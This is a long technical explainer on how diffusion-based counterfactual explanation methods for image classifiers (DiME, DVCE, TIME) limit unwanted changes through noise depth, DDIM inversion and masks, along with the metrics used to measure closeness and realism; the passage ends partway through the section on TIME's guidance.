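# Keeping diffusion counterfactuals close to the original image: noise depth, inversion and masks

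## Diffusion counterfactuals and how closeness is measured

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an edited version of a real image that the classifier labels differently. It shows what would have had to look different for a single decision to change. Saliency maps, another common visual explanation, highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction, whereas a counterfactual gives the viewer an alternative image to compare with the original. Since 2022, researchers have made many counterfactuals with diffusion models, which generate realistic images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

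Comparing an image with its counterfactual is informative only if the two differ in little beyond what changed the classifier's label. Suppose a classifier labels a portrait "not smiling", and an editing method alters this original image until the label becomes "smiling", the target class. If the two portraits differ only at the mouth, the viewer learns that a change at the mouth was enough to change the label. Often the edit also changes other parts of the image. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), who introduced the method ACE in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, noted that denoising may change the hairstyle when the smile is the target. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a 15-step guided edit that flipped the smile label for 90.3 per cent of faces, but the map of differences showed strong changes in the hair and background as well as at the mouth.

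A viewer cannot tell from such a pair what caused the flip. It may have been the smile, or it may have been the brighter background, if smiling people in the training photographs tended to stand before brighter backgrounds and the classifier learned that pattern. The background would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier's builders don't want it to use. The edited portrait is equally consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show which feature changed the prediction.

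### The task and its adversarial solution

Write x for the original image, x′ for the edited one, f for the classifier, y′ for the target class and d for some distance between images. The task is then:

minimise d(x′, x) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) set the problem up this way in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, and add that practitioners often relax the constraint into a penalty and minimise λ·L(f(x′), y′) + d(x′, x). Here L is a loss that falls as the classifier's confidence in the target class rises, and λ sets the weight of L relative to the distance d.

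A literal solution to the problem can explain nothing, because deep classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, changes too small for a person to notice that still alter the predicted class. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction favours the target class. The result can meet the constraint and lie closer to the original than any image with a real smile, but the two portraits look identical to a viewer. A counterfactual must therefore also be realistic, meaning that the edited image should look like a genuine picture and the change should be one that a person can see and interpret.

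The line between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is less settled. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) hold that a counterfactual must really belong to the target class, whereas an adversarial example only fools the classifier. They check class membership with a committee of other classifiers trained on the same dataset, which they admit is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

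This criterion can reject edits that reveal a classifier's shortcuts. Jeanneret and colleagues suspected from their counterfactuals that a smile classifier relied on high cheekbones. They tried it on a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and it predicted "smiling". Suppose an edit raises the cheekbones and leaves the mouth unchanged. The person is still not smiling, so true class membership would put the edit among the adversarial examples, unless the committee had learned the same shortcut from the same data, in which case the edit would pass for the wrong reason. Yet the edit is visible and realistic, and it exposes a fault in the classifier that adding a genuine smile would not reveal. For explaining a classifier, visible and realistic change seems the better test.

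One way to get meaningful changes is to train the classifier to resist adversarial perturbations, since the gradients of such robust classifiers tend to produce them. This usually lowers accuracy, and it replaces the classifier that needed explaining. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead used gradients from a separate robust classifier and projected them onto a cone around the gradient of the classifier under study, so the resulting explanation is partly of the robust classifier. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, found that the two classifiers' gradients lay more than 60 degrees apart in about 97.7 per cent of the pairs they collected, and judged that the classifier under study had only a marginal influence on the pictures.

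The remaining option is to rely on the diffusion model. Denoising removes the fine-grained noise that makes up adversarial perturbations, and it moves the image towards the kind of image the model was trained on.

### Noise, denoising and guidance

A diffusion model rests on two processes. The forward process mixes an image with Gaussian noise. For any step t between 0 and T, the noisy state is

z_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

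where ε is a sample of standard Gaussian noise with the same dimensions as the image. The number ᾱ_t is the share of the original signal's variance that survives. It equals the product (1−β_1)(1−β_2)…(1−β_t), where the β's are small variances that the model's designers fix in advance, and it falls from 1 at the start to nearly 0 at step T. At ᾱ_t = 0.9 the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise 0.32; at ᾱ_t = 0.1 the weights trade places. One application of the formula reaches any noise level directly.

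The reverse process has no such shortcut. At each step, a neural network ε_θ(z_t, t) predicts the noise in the current state z_t. That prediction determines the mean μ(z_t) of a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ(z_t), from which the sampler draws the slightly cleaner state z_{t−1}. Repeating this step eventually gives a clean image. Starting from pure noise produces a new random face. To edit an existing face, one adds noise to the original up to some intermediate step τ, the noise depth, and denoises from there.

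Nothing so far involves the classifier, and denoising alone seldom changes a label. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, which introduced the method DiME, found that noising and denoising faces without any steering flipped only 8.6 per cent of them. Guidance supplies the steering. It shifts the mean of each denoising step along the classifier's gradient, so that the sampler draws

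z_{t−1} ~ N( μ(z_t) + s Σ(z_t) ∇ log p(y′ | z_t), Σ(z_t) )

where p(y′ | z_t) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class, the gradient is with respect to z_t, and s sets the strength. The justification is Bayes' rule. The gradient of log p(z_t | y′) is the gradient of log p(z_t) plus the gradient of log p(y′ | z_t). The diffusion model has learned the first term, which points towards realistic images, and the classifier contributes the second.

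The formula applies the classifier to z_t, a noisy image, so guidance as first designed used a classifier trained on noisy images. The classifier being explained has usually been trained only on clean ones, and its gradients on noisy input are of little use. Jeanneret and colleagues compared two ways of applying the same face classifier on a small random validation set. Gradients taken directly on the noisy states flipped the classifier's decision for 19.7 per cent of the images, against 97.9 per cent when the classifier received a denoised version of each state.

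So the method needs a clean-image estimate, a prediction of the noise-free image from the noisy state. DiME obtains one by running the remaining denoising steps to the end at every step, which is slow. The noising formula offers a much cheaper route. Put the network's prediction in place of the unknown ε and solve for x:

x̂(z_t) = ( z_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(z_t, t) ) / √ᾱ_t

This is Tweedie's formula written for a network that predicts noise. The classifier then evaluates x̂(z_t), and its gradient with respect to z_t follows from the chain rule. Backpropagating through the diffusion network takes a lot of memory. Väth and colleagues, who used four 80-gigabyte GPUs, named it as the largest demand in their experiments.

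The one-step estimate x̂ also becomes less accurate as noise increases. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of all the noise samples compatible with z_t, so x̂ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced z_t. These images are nearly identical at low noise, but at high noise they include many different faces, and their average is blurry. Errors in the predicted noise also affect x̂ more, because they are multiplied by √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), which is one third at ᾱ_t = 0.9 and three at ᾱ_t = 0.1. Zeng and colleagues attribute unstable classifier gradients partly to this approximation error.

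### Penalties and limits

Noise erases detail, and the denoiser has to generate new detail in its place. This causes much of the unwanted change in hair and background, separately from any effect of the classifier's gradient. Three techniques limit it. Restricting the noise depth means adding only part of the noise, so that the layout of the original survives and the denoiser has less to generate. Inversion replaces randomly drawn noise with noise computed from the original image, so that the diffusion model regenerates that image unless something steers it elsewhere. A mask marks the pixels that may change, and the method copies the rest from the original.

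One way to check inversion is to run the whole procedure without requesting a change and measure how much the output differs from the input, since any difference comes from the method itself. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) formalises this check for a related problem, causal counterfactuals that alter an attribute of the image rather than a classifier's output.

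The older method adds a distance penalty to the loss, the d(x′, x) of the relaxed task. The optimisation will still alter the hair if the gain in target-class confidence outweighs the added distance penalty. The penalty also needs a weight, which Farid and colleagues tuned by hand to values between 0.3 and 3.3 across five combinations of dataset and model variant. For images that were hard to flip, they suggested raising the classifier weight and lowering the distance weight, but warned that the counterfactual might then end up farther from the original.

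A mask applied to the final image keeps the pixels outside it identical to the original, regardless of the weights. Noise depth and inversion give the edit a better starting point, but strong enough guidance can still move the image away from it. These techniques can also be combined. For example, ACE first searches with a distance penalty and then applies a mask.

### The measures

The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class. It measures only whether the image crosses the decision boundary, so an invisible perturbation scores as well as a convincing smile. Most of the other measures assess how much the image changed to produce the flip. The DiME paper computes several of its measures on successful flips only, which affects comparisons between methods with different flip rates.

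L1 is the simplest measure of closeness. It adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values (some papers report the average), and lower is better. It gives every pixel the same weight, regardless of importance. Farid and colleagues caution that unimportant fine detail can distort it. For example, redrawn strands of hair may increase L1 more than a changed expression does.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the two images by the activations they produce, patch by patch, in a pretrained network. A lower value again means the images are closer. Väth and colleagues prefer it to pixel distances because it corresponds better to what people see. Researchers also use LPIPS between several counterfactuals of one image to measure diversity, where a higher value means more diverse. DiME scored 0.213 for diversity and ACE scored 0.110 without its mask, but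 Jeanneret and colleagues observed that part of DiME's diversity came from regions that should not have changed, such as the background.

For faces, identity is measured in two ways, both based on the cosine similarity between the feature vectors that a face-recognition network produces for the original and the counterfactual. Face verification accuracy (FVA) is the percentage of pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.5, so it reflects whether the person stays recognisable but not finer differences. Face similarity (FS) is the average similarity across pairs. On the smile task of CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attribute labels, DiME and ACE have almost equal FVA (98.3 and 99.9 per cent) but clearly different FS (0.73 and 0.87).

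S³, or SimSiam similarity, extends the idea to images without faces by taking features from SimSiam, a general-purpose network trained without labels. It rewards preserving the overall content of the picture. An S³ above 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. In Jeanneret and colleagues' reference test, random pairs of images scored 0.43 on S³ and 0.26 on FS, and DiME's smile edits on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution face dataset, scored 0.94 on S³ and 0.67 on FS.

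Realism is a property of the whole set of counterfactuals. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes the originals and the counterfactuals through the Inception image network, computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set, and measures the gap:

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr( Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^½ )

A lower FID is better. Because the comparison set includes each counterfactual's own original, FID also favors methods that barely edit the image. Split FID (sFID) removes this advantage by dividing the images in two, making counterfactuals from one part and comparing them with the untouched originals of the other. The ACE paper averages sFID over ten such splits. Using sFID instead of FID can change which method ranks higher. On the age task of CelebA-HQ, one version of ACE had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.7).

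*Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) introduced counterfactual transition (COUT), a metric that uses the classifier's predictions. Pixels are ranked by how much the edit changed them and pasted into the original image in batches, starting with the most changed. After each batch, the classifier's probabilities for the target class and the original class are recorded. COUT is the area under the target-class curve minus the area under the original-class curve, and it ranges from −1 to 1. With ten batches and a classifier that switches from complete confidence in the original class to complete confidence in the target class, COUT is 0.9 if the switch comes with the first batch and −0.9 if it comes with the last. COUT is therefore high when the most changed pixels are enough to flip the label. It also rises if the classifier becomes more confident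 in the target class after the flip.

The last two measures concern attributes, and improving one tends to worsen the other. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) uses an oracle, a separate network that recognises the face attributes labelled in CelebA, to count how many of them switch between the original and the counterfactual. Lower scores are better because they indicate more isolated edits. Farid and colleagues include the target attribute in the sum, so an edit that changed only the smile would score 1.

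DiME's authors distrusted this reward. Suppose a classifier does rely on several shortcuts. A method that reveals all of them must change several attributes and gets a poor MNAC, while a method that can edit only the mouth gets a good one. Their alternative, Correlation Difference (CD), starts from the correlation c(q, a) between the target attribute q and each other attribute a in the dataset's labels. It then computes the corresponding correlation c′(q, a) between the changes that the edits make to q and to a, as the oracle sees them, and sums the absolute gaps:

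CD = Σ |c(q, a) − c′(q, a)|, summed over the attributes a

A lower CD is also better. Edits score well on CD when attributes change together to the extent that they occur together in the data, whether or not the classifier under study uses that connection. Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with DiVE, an earlier method built on a different kind of generator. On the smile task, DiME had a clearly lower MNAC than DiVE (3.72 versus 4.63), but their CD scores were nearly equal (2.30 versus 2.36).

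## DiME: adding only part of the noise

Noise depth came into counterfactual explanation from image editing. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) designed *SDEdit* to turn rough colour sketches into realistic pictures with a diffusion model trained only on photographs. A user paints a few strokes, called the "guide". The method adds Gaussian noise to the guide up to an intermediate time t₀, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and then denoises it as usual from there. Earlier methods of this kind always started denoising from pure noise.

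This works because noise destroys fine detail sooner than coarse structure. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels out over large areas. Averaging over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels shrinks it a hundredfold. A moderate amount of noise hides the hard edges that make the guide look like a drawing but leaves the broad arrangement of colours visible. The denoiser keeps that arrangement and adds plausible detail that fits it.

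As t₀ increases, the output becomes more realistic but less faithful to the guide. At t₀ = 0 it is the guide itself, and at t₀ = 1 it is a random photograph. Meng and colleagues found this tradeoff in pictures made from simulated stroke paintings, measuring faithfulness by pixel distance from the guide. Values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides. They suggested finding the value for a given task by binary search, asking the user at each step whether the picture should be more faithful or more realistic.

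They also stated a bound on the change. It applies to a version of the noising process that adds noise of standard deviation σ without shrinking the image. Let x_g be the guide, x′ the output, d the number of pixel values, and C an upper limit on the squared length of the network's output (here the score, the direction in which images become more probable). Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

‖x_g − x′‖² ≤ σ² ( Cσ² + d + 2√(−d log δ) − 2 log δ )

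The right-hand side goes to zero with σ, so less noise gives a tighter bound. However, the proof bounds the distance from the *noised* guide to the output, which leaves out the noise separating the noised guide from the original guide. Including that noise makes the constants larger, but the bound still goes to zero with σ. Either way, the bound is loose because C has to cover the largest score at any noise level.

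A counterfactual starts from a real photograph, which has no crude strokes to hide, so the only reason to add noise is to let the classifier's gradient change the image. The best noise depth for an explanation is therefore the smallest at which the prediction still flips.

### The algorithm

DiME combines this partial noising with guidance from the classifier under study. Jeanneret and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels, without using the labels, and ran it with 200 denoising steps. The noise depth is τ = 60, so the edit uses the last 60 of the 200 steps. It proceeds as follows:

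1. Add noise to the original image x to obtain the noisy state z_60.
2. Compute the gradient of a loss on the current clean image. In the first round, the clean image is simply x.
3. Use that gradient to take one guided denoising step, from z_t to z_{t−1}.
4. Denoise z_{t−1} all the way to the end without guidance. The result is the clean image for the next round, which starts again at step 2.
5. After 60 rounds, check the classifier's prediction. If it is still wrong, start again with a larger classifier weight.

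Write x_t for the clean image that belongs to the noisy state z_t. The loss has three terms:

L = λ_c L_class(x_t) + λ_p L_perc(x_t, x) + η ‖z_t − x‖₁

L_class is the negative of the target class's logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. Unlike the gradient of a log-probability, the gradient of a logit doesn't fade as the classifier becomes confident, so DiME keeps pushing towards the target class after the prediction has flipped. L_perc compares x_t with the original through the activations of VGG19, a pretrained image network, and pulls the edit towards the original's content. Its weight λ_p is 30. The last term is an L1 distance computed on the noisy state. Its weight η is only 0.05, chosen to improve pixel closeness without affecting image quality.

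The gradient has to act on z_t, although the first two terms depend on x_t. An exact calculation would backpropagate through every denoising step between the two, up to 60 passes through a large network, and would need too much memory. DiME uses the noising formula as a substitute. If z_t = √ᾱ_t x_t + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε and the noise ε is held fixed, a change in z_t produces a change 1/√ᾱ_t times as large in x_t, and so

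∇_{z_t} L = (1/√ᾱ_t) ∇_{x_t} L

for those two terms. This is an approximation, since the clean image came from a chain of random denoising steps and not from inverting that formula. Each round also relies on a single random x_t where an average over several would be more accurate. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that errors from individual rounds partly cancel over the whole run.

DiME tries the classifier weight λ_c at 8, 10 and then 15, and keeps the first result that flips the prediction, so only images that are harder to flip get stronger guidance. If none of the three values works, the attempt counts as a failure.

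Most of the computing time goes into step 4. The 60 guided steps need 60 calls to the diffusion model, and the unguided runs add 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770, for a total of 1,830. This agrees with the paper's figure of about 1,800 calls per explanation. Both figures cover a single pass, so an image that flips only at the third weight needs about 5,500 calls.

### Why noise depth limits the change

A single number can stand in for an image to show how depth controls change. The calculation that follows is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers. Let x be drawn from a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and add noise:

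z = √ᾱ x + √(1−ᾱ) ε

The noisy value z also has variance 1, and its covariance with x is √ᾱ. For two Gaussian variables this fixes the distribution of the values of x that could have produced a given z:

x | z ~ N( √ᾱ z, 1−ᾱ )

A perfect denoiser without guidance draws its output x′ from exactly this distribution. Once z is known, then, x and x′ are two independent draws with the same mean and with variance 1−ᾱ. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance:

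E[(x′ − x)²] = 2(1−ᾱ)

The expected squared change is 0.2 at ᾱ = 0.9 and 1.0 at ᾱ = 0.5. At ᾱ = 0, where no signal remains, it is 2.0, the same as between two unrelated draws.

The formula is also an upper limit for data that are not Gaussian. For any x with mean 0 and variance 1, the guess √ᾱ z has a mean squared error of 1−ᾱ. The remaining uncertainty about x can't on average exceed this error, so the expected squared change can't exceed 2(1−ᾱ). Real images should stay well below this limit, because neighbouring pixels carry information about one another, which helps the denoiser restore what the noise obscured.

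Step counts are a poor guide to ᾱ. The SDEdit paper gives a noise schedule shared by several widely used diffusion models, under which ᾱ is approximately exp(−0.1u − 9.95u²) after a fraction u of the steps. If DiME's model follows this schedule, as seems likely from the code it uses, then ᾱ is about 0.40 at step 60 of 200, so 30 per cent of the steps remove about 60 per cent of the signal's variance. The limit on the squared change would be 1.2, on a scale where 2.0 means unrelated images.

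The limit is an average over images and noise draws, so individual pixels can exceed it. Unusual content changes most on average, because the denoiser pulls rare values back towards common ones. For a fixed starting value x, the same calculation gives an expected squared change of (1−ᾱ)²x² + 1−ᾱ². At ᾱ = 0.5, this is 0.75 for the most common value, x = 0, and 3.0 for the rare value x = 3.

Faces show the same pattern. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME's edits left coarse structure almost unaltered but failed to reproduce the exact shape of pendants and hands, which are uncommon in this collection of portraits and unrelated to smiling or age.

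SDEdit could already prevent such losses when the user knows which region to edit. In its masked version, every denoising step replaces the pixels outside the mask with the original pixels plus noise at that step's level. The noise falls to zero by the end, so those pixels return to their original values. DiME has no mask, and every pixel passes through the denoiser.

Guidance can also push the edit past the limit, because the calculation assumes no guidance. A smaller depth restrains guidance by leaving fewer steps in which the gradient can act, but a strong enough gradient overcomes this. Oueslati and colleagues tested a diffusion method with a fixed starting step and raised only the classifier's weight, from 0.03 to 0.1. The faces developed unnatural white patches and began to lose their identity. As the flip rate approached 100 per cent, sFID rose above 24. The weight they chose for their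 main comparison gave an sFID of 11.65 and already flipped 99.8 per cent of the faces.

### What the ablations measured

On the full CelebA tasks, DiME flipped 97.6 per cent of images for smiling and 98.9 per cent for age. Its FID on the smile task was 3.17, against 36.8 for DiVE when DiVE ran long enough to flip a comparable 92.0 per cent. The authors attribute the gap partly to the diffusion model's quality and partly to the limited noise depth, since DiVE has to compress the whole image and loses details it can't rebuild. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

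Jeanneret and colleagues got more direct evidence about depth from an ablation, an experiment that varies one component of a method at a time. They used a small random validation set from CelebA. They measured L1 only on successful flips, and measured realism with FID⁺, a version of FID computed on equal numbers of successful counterfactuals. FID⁺ values depend on the number of images used, so they are comparable only within one experiment.

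| Noise depth τ | Flip rate | L1 | FID⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 0.0406 | 20.19 |
| 60 | 97.9% | 0.0430 | 20.94 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 0.0479 | 23.21 |

More noise produced more flips but also larger changes and less realistic images, and this trade-off worsened as the noise increased. Going from 50 to 60 steps raised the flip rate by 5.5 percentage points and L1 by 6 per cent. Going from 60 to 70 raised the flip rate by only 1.8 points and L1 by 11 per cent, and FID⁺ rose three times as much as it had between 50 and 60. This supports the choice of 60, at least among three values on one small set. The L1 advantage of τ = 50 is probably somewhat overstated, because L1 excludes the images that failed to flip, and those probably needed larger edits.

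Raising the classifier weight also produces more flips. With τ = 60 and a single fixed weight, the flip rate was 80.1 per cent at λ_c = 8, 88.0 at 10 and 97.7 at 15. L1 rose only from 0.0427 to 0.0446 over this range, but FID⁺ rose from 22.93 to 25.87. "Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations" attributes this to strong gradients, which add noise that the diffusion model didn't meet in training and can't remove, leaving artefacts. It also suggests that these artefacts may coincide with patterns the classifier responds to. Some of the extra flips could then be closer to adversarial examples than to explanations, and L1 would hardly reflect the difference.

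Trying the weights in ascending order avoids most of this problem. It flipped the prediction for 97.9 per cent of the images, as many as the largest weight alone, with an L1 of 0.0430 and an FID⁺ of 22.48. The average probability of the target class among successful flips was lower, at 0.92 compared with 0.98 at the fixed weight of 15. This lower confidence is reasonable for an explanation, since the prediction only has to change.

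The tests of unguided denoising and of gradients taken directly on noisy states ("direct" below) were part of a larger experiment on the guidance, which included two more variants. "Original-image gradient" reuses the classifier's gradient on the unedited photograph at every step, and "early stopping" ends the guided process as soon as a clean image flips the prediction.

| Variant | Flip rate | L1 | Mean target-class probability |
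|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 8.6% | 0.0492 | 0.74 |
| Direct | 19.7% | 0.0454 | 0.70 |
| Original-image gradient | 70.0% | 0.0624 | 0.86 |
| Early stopping | 97.3% | 0.0467 | 0.65 |
| DiME | 97.9% | 0.0430 | 0.92 |

The unguided control is the most informative row for closeness. Noising and denoising without a classifier changed the pixels more than the complete method did, so at this depth redrawn detail may account for much of the difference between an original and its counterfactual. DiME's lower figure suggests that its distance terms recover some of that detail. The comparison is imperfect because L1 covers only the 8.6 per cent of unguided images that happened to flip, and a chance flip is more likely where the denoiser redrew a lot.

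Surprisingly, stopping at the first flip gave a higher L1 than the full run. This is probably because the remaining steps, besides increasing the classifier's confidence, give the perceptual and L1 terms time to pull the image back towards the original. The original-image gradient produced the largest L1 of all because it does not reflect changes already made, and so keeps pushing the image in the same direction.

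In five runs with different random seeds, DiME changed the images by almost the same total amount, with an L1 of 0.0430 or 0.0431, but the pictures differed visibly. The flip rate stayed between 97.6 and 98.2 per cent. In the examples that Jeanneret and colleagues show, the clean images change most around steps 48 and 36 and hardly at all near the end. The large alterations therefore happen in the noisiest part of the run, which a smaller τ would cut off.

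Some target classes may require changes to more of the image than others. DiME's FVA was 98.3 per cent for smiling but 95.3 per cent for age. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect this is because a smile is confined to a small area, whereas signs of age and the classifier's gradients for age are spread over the whole face. They did not test this on other attributes.

### DVCE: a deeper start with a stronger distance term

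The method DVCE, from *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, also starts from a partly noised image, but at a deeper step, 100 of 200. This depth was chosen by comparing example images made from 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps. (Väth and colleagues state that DiME also starts halfway, but DiME's own setting is 60 of 200.) Under the schedule described above, which applies to the diffusion model that DVCE uses, ᾱ is only about 0.08 at the halfway point. DVCE therefore relies more on its distance penalty, the L1 distance between the original and the one-step clean-image estimate. It rescales the gradients of the classifier and the penalty to unit length, then multiplies them by 0.1 and 0.15, so for every image the pull towards the original is 1.5 times as strong as the pull towards the target class. DVCE could thus use the same weights for all images and classifiers, whereas DiME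 may need three attempts. DVCE makes a single pass of about 100 denoising steps, compared with DiME's 1,830 calls, although each step also requires backpropagation through the diffusion model.

DVCE's edits are still fairly large. An older method uses a robust classifier to optimise the pixels directly, within a fixed distance of the original. DVCE's images were more realistic than that method's (FID 17.6 against 25.6) but farther from the originals (LPIPS 0.35 against 0.20). Twenty machine-learning researchers rated 44 sets of images and found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0 per cent of DVCE's edits, against 48.4 per cent of the older method's. They judged DVCE's changes subtle slightly less often, in 45.0 per cent of cases against 50.6.

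An experiment by Väth and colleagues suggests that most of this distance doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned. They applied their own implementation of DVCE to a network with random weights, whose gradients contain no information about any class. The edited images had an average LPIPS of 0.26 from their originals, compared with 0.29 for two accurate classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin. Part of the 0.26 came from the separate robust classifier that DVCE uses to clean up the gradients. In 14 to 23 per cent of cases, other trained networks assigned the edited image to the target class, which the random network couldn't have caused. Without the robust classifier, the distance was still about 0.22 for the random network, compared with 0.25 for the two accurate ones. Random gradients also disturb an image, so noise depth can't account for all of the 0.22.

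## TIME: recovering the image's noise by DDIM inversion

DiME and DVCE use random noise, so the denoiser must generate any detail the noise hides. Inversion avoids this by computing the noise from the original image. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses this idea in TIME, a counterfactual method that needs the classifier's predictions but not its gradients.

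### Sampling without randomness

The sampler described earlier draws fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise leads to a different image each time. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed this randomness without retraining the network. They noticed that the training loss depends only on how each noisy state relates to the clean image, and not on how one noisy state relates to the next. A single trained network therefore serves a whole family of samplers, including one with no random term. This sampler, DDIM, takes the step

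z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂(z_t) + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) ε_θ(z_t, t)

The network splits the noisy state into a clean-image estimate and predicted noise, and the formula remixes them in the proportions of the next lower noise level. The starting noise therefore determines the final image. DDIM can also skip noise levels. With models trained on 1,000 levels, it produced images of comparable quality in 20 to 100 steps.

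Song and colleagues pointed out that the procedure also runs in the other direction. Inversion starts from the original image, z_0 = x, and mixes the same two ingredients in the proportions of the next higher noise level:

z_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} x̂(z_t) + √(1−ᾱ_{t+1}) ε_θ(z_t, t)

The picture fades as the noise level rises, as it does with random noise, but the noise from DDIM inversion has a pattern that depends on the image. This pattern carries the detail the denoiser needs to reconstruct the image.

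### The error in each step

Inversion would be exact if each step used the same noise prediction as the sampling step it undoes. That sampling step starts from z_{t+1}, so its prediction is ε_θ(z_{t+1}, t+1). During inversion, z_{t+1} is still unknown, so the formula uses the prediction at z_t instead. (Some versions give the network z_t with the label t+1, which leaves the same problem.) The two predictions are close when the steps are small, but not equal. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) notes that the resulting errors accumulate from step to step, and *FreeInv* (2025) describes how the reconstruction then departs from the inversion path.

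A one-number example shows how much the round trip loses. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Let x again be a draw from N(0, 1), and describe the noise level by the angle θ = arccos √ᾱ, which runs from 0° for a clean image to 90° for pure noise. The noisy value is then z = x cos θ + ε sin θ. A perfect network predicts cos θ · z for the clean value and sin θ · z for the noise. An inversion step from θ to θ+Δ gives

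cos(θ+Δ) cos θ · z + sin(θ+Δ) sin θ · z = cos Δ · z

and a sampling step from θ+Δ back to θ also multiplies its input by cos Δ. To undo that sampling step, the inversion step would have to divide by cos Δ. It multiplies instead, so the value shrinks on the way up and again on the way down. With N equal steps between the clean value and pure noise, Δ is π/2N, and the round trip multiplies x by

cos(π/2N)^{2N} ≈ exp(−π²/4N)

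The round trip therefore returns about 78 per cent of the value with 10 steps and 95 per cent with 50. The expected squared change is about 0.05 with 10 steps and 0.002 with 50, compared with 2.0 for random noise at the same depth.

A shallower inversion loses less. At ᾱ = 0.5 the angle is 45°, half the full distance, so an inversion with the same step size needs 5 steps instead of 10. This round trip returns 88 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the 10-step round trip to pure noise. Spreading all 10 steps over the shorter distance raises this to 94 per cent.

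Stopping the inversion early probably helps less with real images. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that the approximation is worst in the first inversion steps, close to the clean image, even when they divided the process into 1,000 steps. Every inversion includes those steps, however early it stops.

The example reproduces this pattern if x varies less than the noise does, as fine detail in an image would. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, a 50-step round trip returns only 78 per cent of the value. Nearly all of the loss happens in the first five steps, since a round trip that turns back after them, at ᾱ ≈ 0.98, returns 79 per cent. The noise hides small variations almost immediately, so the correct noise prediction changes fastest in those early steps, and the prediction from one step earlier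 is a poor substitute.

Song and colleagues measured the round-trip error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. These values correspond to typical errors of about 12, 5 and 1 per cent of the brightness range. The squared error fell sixfold between 10 and 50 steps, whereas it falls about twentyfold in the simple example with standard deviation 1. Fine detail may account for some of this difference.

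More computation per step also helps. Fixed-point iteration, for example, puts each estimate of z_{t+1} back into the formula and recomputes it until it settles. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on generated faces, this cut the squared reconstruction error from 0.029 to 0.00002 but raised the running time from 1.5 to 15 seconds per image.

### How TIME makes a counterfactual

TIME uses Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model that denoises a compressed version of the image under the direction of a text prompt. A prompt such as "a smiling person" would describe what people mean by a smile, which may not be what the classifier responds to. TIME therefore learns new words from the classifier's own decisions. Its learning method, textual inversion, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and adjusts only the vector of numbers that represents a new word, until prompts containing that word help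 the model to denoise a chosen set of images. (It shares only a name with the inversion of images into noise.) The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Learn a context word from all the training images, without labels. For a face dataset, it captures how these portraits generally look.
2. For each class, learn a class word from the images that the classifier assigns to that class. The prompt combines the context word and the class word.
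3. Invert the original image under the prompt for its predicted class, and stop at an intermediate noise depth τ.
4. Denoise from there under the prompt for the target class.
5. Check the classifier's prediction. If it hasn't flipped, repeat steps 3 and 4 with a greater depth, stronger guidance or both.

Each context or class "word" consists of three learned vectors, which Jeanneret and colleagues trained for 800 iterations. TIME uses the classifier only to sort the training images in step 2 and to label images before and after the edit, so it can explain a classifier whose weights are secret. However, its explanations are less directly linked to how the classifier makes decisions, because a class word can pick up anything that the images in its class have in common. If the faces classified as smiling also tend to wear more make-up, the word may come to mean both, even if the classifier does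 not use make-up.

In step 3, TIME uses EDICT at its default setting instead of plain DDIM inversion. EDICT is a modified form of DDIM whose steps can be reversed exactly, so TIME avoids the approximation described above, though it can't restore what Stable Diffusion's compression has lost. The inversion stops after 25 to 35 of the full 50 steps.

Exact inversion created a new difficulty. Jeanneret and colleagues found that many images now resisted editing, so TIME needs guidance to move them. It can't use the classifier's gradient for this. The usual alternative is classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's noise prediction under the prompt C with its prediction under an empty prompt ∅ and exaggerates the difference:

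ε_guided = (1+w) ε_θ(z_t, t, C) − w ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

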